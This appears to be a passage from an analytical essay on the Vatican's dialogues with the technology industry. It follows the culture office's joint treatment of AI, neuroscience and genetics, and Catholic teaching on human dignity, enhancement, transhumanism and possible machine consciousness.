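The obvious objection to these talks is that they lend companies respectability without binding them to anything, which critics of the industry call "ethics washing". The Vatican was warned of this risk when Smith described the stem cell agreement as a seal of approval while her company, NeoStem, was looking for investors. An AI company worth many billions needs such help less, but it still benefits from a photograph with the pope if its products frighten people.

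Dialogue also has a selection problem, because the technologists who accept an invitation to Rome tend to be those who want AI to go ahead with some restraint. At a Vatican conference on technology, art and the mind, for example, the philosopher and technology entrepreneur Dmitry Volkov compared AI to a racing car, which needs excellent brakes, according to Independent Catholic News' *AI will provide 'an explosion of creativity, but brakes are needed'*. The comparison is sensible, but it assumes that AI development will go ahead, so someone who doubts that it should would find little in the comparison to discuss.

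Tighe has worked on a different kind of contact. *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022), an interview with him, describes two joint projects. One brings together scholars at Catholic universities to discuss AI, and the other brings together Catholic leaders in the technology industry who want to see it developed ethically. Like Trafny's choice of NeoStem, the second project starts with people who already share the Church's values. They can raise concerns in their daily work, which a visiting cardinal cannot. But they also have careers to protect and may find it hard to oppose a profitable product.

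The usual reply to the objection is that if the Church stayed silent, it would leave the questions to the companies. This reply is right but incomplete. Engineers will decide how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager whether or not a bishop has spoken to them, and Trafny's point about timing applies here because such decisions are harder to reverse once millions of people rely on the product. Condemning AI as a whole would also be strange, since it is used both to read medical scans and to write propaganda.

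But the reply only shows that talking is better than silence, and the Church has other choices. It can talk to companies and also criticise them in public, as popes have done with arms manufacturers. It can spend as much time with the workers and patients whom AI affects as with the executives who sell it. It can also ask for something specific before it lends its name, as Trafny did when he required partners to stay away from embryos. The talks seem worth having, since they require little and a few of the participants may act on what they hear. But there is little evidence that they have changed what companies do. The Vatican could get better evidence by asking companies for commitments that outsiders can check, though the Minerva Dialogues are badly suited to that under their present confidentiality rule.

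## Why did the culture office take up AI together with neuroscience?

The culture office took up AI together with neuroscience because its leaders thought both fields, along with genetics, were changing people's idea of what a human being is. It discussed all three at its plenary assembly of 15–18 November 2017, "The Future of Humanity: New Challenges to Anthropology". Tighe told Green that the office's formal work on AI began there.

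The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, another Vatican body, had started earlier, with a conference on the power and limits of AI in late 2016. Tighe thought that questions about work, bias and inequality were easier for the Church because they fitted its existing social teaching. He found it more interesting that AI makes people "think again about what makes us human".

### The 2017 assembly

America counted 83 participants, while Catholic World Report's *Pope* (2017) counted about 54 members and consultors, or advisers, of the council. The rest were presumably guests. Participants included cardinals, bishops, theologians, philosophers, scientists and technologists, and not all of them were Catholic. According to SIR, the assembly first surveyed current ideas of the human being, and then scientists presented their research in three panels: medicine and genetics, neuroscience, and AI.

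Rafael Vicuña, a molecular geneticist from Chile, explained that gene editing might cure diseases but also depersonalise procreation. Kevin FitzGerald, a Jesuit bioethicist at Georgetown University, worried that it would encourage belief in one perfect kind of human body. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the assembly that humans should control autonomous weapons. He also asked how America's 3.1 million truck drivers would earn a living if driverless vehicles replaced them. Salobir, the founder of the Minerva Dialogues, expected automation to affect 60 to 70 per cent of jobs.

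America's report names no neuroscientist, so the panel on the brain is the hardest to reconstruct. The report also suggests that the AI speakers talked mostly about jobs, weapons and control. The link between AI and the soul seems to have come mainly from the churchmen.

None of these three reports mentions Trafny, though he probably had some part in preparing the meeting, since his department dealt with the natural sciences. Ravasi said that he himself had convened the assembly, and he and Tighe explained its purpose to reporters, so the stated reasons for treating the fields together are theirs and the pope's.

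Pope Francis spoke on the last day of the plenary session. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Session* (2017), he welcomed the cures that genetics had made possible but warned that people might also use it to "program" chosen qualities into human beings. He said that neuroscience had put the soul, self-awareness and freedom in an unprecedented light, and that some people now seriously doubted them. He was milder about "autonomous and thinking machines", saying that they lead people to reflect on what makes humans different. He also conceded that the Church's basic ideas about the human being needed "further in-depth examination".

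### The common thread

Catholic teaching treats a person as a single being, both bodily and spiritual, rather than a soul occupying a body. Intellect and will belong to the soul, but a human being normally needs the body's help to know things. Each of the three sciences challenges a different part of this account.

If the body is part of the person, anyone who redesigns the body by changing its genes also redesigns the person to some extent. Parents who chose genes for a better memory would decide part of who their child is before the child could object.

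Neuroscience raises questions about freedom and responsibility. Suppose a scan shows that a certain pattern of brain activity comes before a man's decision to steal. That activity has physical causes, such as his genes and upbringing, and his lawyer may ask in what sense the decision was his own. A Catholic can answer that we should expect brain activity in a being who thinks with a body, and that finding it does not prove that nothing else is involved. Many secular philosophers would answer that a decision can have physical causes and still be free, provided it follows from the man's own reasons. Speaking to SIR, Ravasi criticized "functionalist reductionism", the belief that the brain's functions fully explain the mind, which he thought put responsibility and conscience at risk.

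AI reproduces some results of thought without a living body. A chatbot can argue a case or write a passable sermon, but Catholics do not believe it has a soul. Either such work does not require a soul, or the chatbot is doing something different from what people do.

The best reason for studying neuroscience and AI together seems to be that they could jointly challenge the idea that human thought needs more than a mechanism, though nobody from the culture office is known to have put it this way. Neuroscientists can show that thinking involves a mechanism but not that the mechanism is enough, while AI developers can show that a mechanism is enough to produce the results, but perhaps by a route quite unlike the human one. If brains and machines turned out to work in similar ways, it would be harder to maintain that human thought needs anything more. There is some evidence of similarity. Olah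 (2026), speaking for Anthropic at the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, said that his researchers keep finding structures in AI models that mirror results from human neuroscience.

### A restored ability and a raised one

A brain implant can involve all these questions. Electrodes record the activity of nerve cells that normally control movement. Software trained on such recordings identifies the intended movement, and a wheelchair or robotic arm carries it out. For a paralysed woman, the implant restores a lost ability, and a Catholic objection to that is hard to find.

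The difficulty comes with enhancement, where a device does more than restore lost function. Suppose a healthy adult remembers 10 words from a list of 15, and a head injury cuts a patient's score to 4. A memory implant that brings the patient back to 10 is a treatment, but the same implant is an enhancement if it raises a healthy person's score from 10 to 14.

But an old man who remembers 7 words may be normal for his age, so whether raising his score to 10 counts as treatment depends on whom he is compared with. Surgeons might also be able to set the injured patient's implant to 14 as easily as to 10. The distinction therefore works poorly in the cases people are likely to argue about, although it works well in clear ones.

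In *Catholic Perspectives on Human Biotechnological Enhancement*, the Oxford scholars Pinsent and Biggins find that Catholic culture has encouraged external devices for therapy, but that Catholic views on internal enhancements are not clear-cut. They propose asking, among other things, whether an enhancement sustains "thoughtful attention", or at least does not impede it. A memory implant that kept interrupting its user would do badly on this criterion even if she scored highly on memory tests. They also ask whether the user can still receive experiences that sanctify the mind, but people who doubt that such experiences exist will not find this criterion persuasive.

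The paralysed woman's implant also raises the question of responsibility. If the software misread her intention and the wheelchair injured somebody, she would not have chosen that movement, and the software cannot be held responsible. *Antiqua et nova*, the 2025 note by the Vatican's doctrine and culture offices, holds that only human beings are moral agents and that people must remain accountable at each stage of AI's use. Responsibility could therefore fall on the manufacturer, the doctor and perhaps the woman herself, but the note's position does not settle how to divide the blame.

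### The health conferences of 2018 and 2021

Enhancement came up again at the *Unite to Cure* conference in April 2018. The Pontifical Council for Culture's agenda lists a 35-minute session on virtual reality, implantable devices and other new technology. The two speakers came from the chip designer Arm and from Samsung, the moderator was the television doctor Mehmet Öz, and the panel included no ethicist or theologian.

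How We Get To Next's *Quality Over Quantity* describes an hour-long panel on "extreme life extension" with a priest, a rabbi, a Mormon elder, the director of the US National Institutes of Health and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. All of them supported raising average life expectancy to 100 or 120 years, but only Diamandis wanted to live to 250. When they discussed uploading a person's consciousness to a computer, the Mormon elder, Dale Renlund, said that having a body was essential to being human, a view a Catholic theologian could also have expressed.

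Trafny had five minutes for opening remarks on the second morning. In the organisers' press release (Cura Foundation, 2018), he said he hoped to show that faith and science can "feed on each other symbiotically" and reduce suffering. His only known comments on enhancement that week were about genes, not the brain. Francis also spoke about changing DNA and didn't mention AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the International Conference* (2018), he repeated his warning from the plenary assembly that not everything technically possible is ethically acceptable.

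The next conference, "Exploring the Mind, Body & Soul", took place online from 6 to 8 May 2021 and was closer to the assembly's theme. Its programme, *The Relationship Between Mind, Body and Soul Roundtable*, includes sessions called "What Does it Mean to be Human?" and "The Ethics of Data and AI". Trafny gave an "Overview and Observations", but no text of it has been found. The nearest substitute is his sentence on AI in a newsletter from the same year.

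In his message to the conference, Francis (2021) pointed out that its three categories of body, mind and soul differed somewhat from the classical Christian view of the person as a unity of body and soul. The difference matters for AI. If the mind is separate from the soul, scientists can explain it and leave the soul to theologians. The classical view does not allow this division because it places intellect and will in the soul, so a complete mechanical account of the intellect would be an account of something the Church considers spiritual.

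Cardinal Parolin told the same conference that human beings are unique in their rationality, moral conscience, aesthetic sense and openness to the transcendent, Vatican News' *Cardinal Parolin* reports. He was comparing people with other animals, and his list has the same weakness as Trafny's description of the soul when applied to AI. The culture office returned to the comparison with machines in October 2021, at a symposium with the German embassy on AI and "the Idea of the Human Person", according to the National Catholic Reporter (2021). The pandemic had delayed the symposium by more than a year.

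### What the Church now teaches

*Antiqua et nova* is the fullest answer so far to the question the 2017 assembly raised. It distinguishes two meanings of intelligence. In human beings, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, bound up with the body, emotions, relationships and moral life. In AI research, it means performing tasks. Its example is the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The test measures whether the responses are right, however the machine produced them. According to the document, AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

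They give two arguments for this. The first is that AI has no body, does not grow up, and cannot feel empathy or form real relationships. The second is that a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as a brilliant engineer.

The argument about worth serves the Church's purposes much better than claims about what AI cannot do, which may go out of date. The drafters seem to know this, since they write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. If human dignity depended on such abilities, every improvement in AI and every disabling illness would threaten it. But no advance in AI could refute the claim that people have dignity regardless of what they can do. This argument fully persuades only those who accept its religious basis, although many secular defenders of human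 rights reach a similar conclusion for other reasons.

Leo XIV gave the subject greater authority by addressing it in an encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. The philosopher Pietro Perconti, who was not speaking for the Church, summarised its central point for Independent Catholic News as "pay attention to human beings". He thought this was a human requirement as well as a religious one. It also resembles the first principle Francis offered scientists in 2017, that a person is an end and not a means, which is compatible with believing that a machine might think.

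The sharpest official criticism of enhancement is in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, which advises the doctrine office. Leo XIV approved its publication. The commission quotes Francis's 2017 remark about re-examining anthropology. It defines transhumanism as the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, and calls transhumanism's pursuit of immortality "both naive and arrogant". It treats posthumanism separately, as a movement whose supporters doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and want to blur the boundary between people and machines. Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, reports that the commission judged both projects "dehumanizing".

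Transhumanists would dispute some of this. Their own FAQ definition, quoted in the National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains*, includes improving the human condition through "applied reason" and making the technologies widely available. That second aim partly answers the commission's charge of individualism, though it may be hard to achieve.

Some Catholic scholars go further than the commission and call transhumanism a heresy. In *Panelists*, Heatherington (2025) reports on a discussion at the Catholic University of America titled "Transhumanism: The Last Heresy?" Jan Bentz, who teaches at Blackfriars in Oxford, argued that utopians, including transhumanists, mistake worldly progress for redemption. Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist, said that transhumanists have an acute sense of the consequences of sin, such as sickness and death, but have lost the rest of the story of salvation. Baggot's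 criticism is the more interesting one because he grants that transhumanists want something Christians also want.

But "heresy" is probably the wrong word. In Catholic law a heretic is a baptised person who obstinately denies a truth of the faith, and many transhumanists were never baptised. The label also makes it harder to separate the aim of living forever from more modest ones. In an interview with Camosy in *Moral transhumanism*, the Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov uses "human enhancement" for anything that takes people beyond normal, healthy functioning, which includes much that nobody would call a rival religion.

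### Are minds mechanisms?

The International Center for Consciousness Studies, whose founder Dmitry Volkov holds the opposing view, held one day of its annual conference inside the Vatican in September 2026. Volkov told Independent Catholic News that he believed human beings are "mechanistic systems" and expected similar phenomena to appear in computers. He concluded that people will eventually see conscious AI and "have to learn how to manage it". He said research was still at too early a stage, so this was a forecast and not a claim about existing chatbots.

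He seems to reason that human beings are conscious mechanisms, so a mechanism can be conscious, and a computer might be too. Catholics reject the first premise, at least if "mechanism" is meant to describe the whole person. The last step is also open to doubt. A computer can simulate digestion in great detail without digesting anything. Consciousness may likewise depend on what brains are made of, so someone could believe that people are purely physical and still doubt that software will ever feel pain.

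At the heresy panel, the neuroscientist Wael Taji Miller made the related point that no credible scientist has shown that consciousness can be transferred to a machine. This is a good reason not to count on mind uploading, but it is weaker evidence against conscious AI, which would not require transferring anyone's consciousness.

Evidence from inside AI models may not settle the matter either. Olah said that his group had found internal states in AI models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief. Volkov could see this as early evidence for his view. But *Antiqua et nova* could also be right, because a state can function as fear without anybody being afraid. It is not obvious what experiment would decide between the two views.

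The Vatican session discussed whether friendship, care and romance between people and artificial companions make sense. The two dicasteries had already answered in 2025 that AI can only simulate relationships and is "a tool, not a person". If Volkov is right, that answer will be wrong about some future machine, and the Church will have to ask what people owe that machine. The argument from dignity would not help much, because it protects human beings as made in the image of God and does not cover a conscious machine made by a company.
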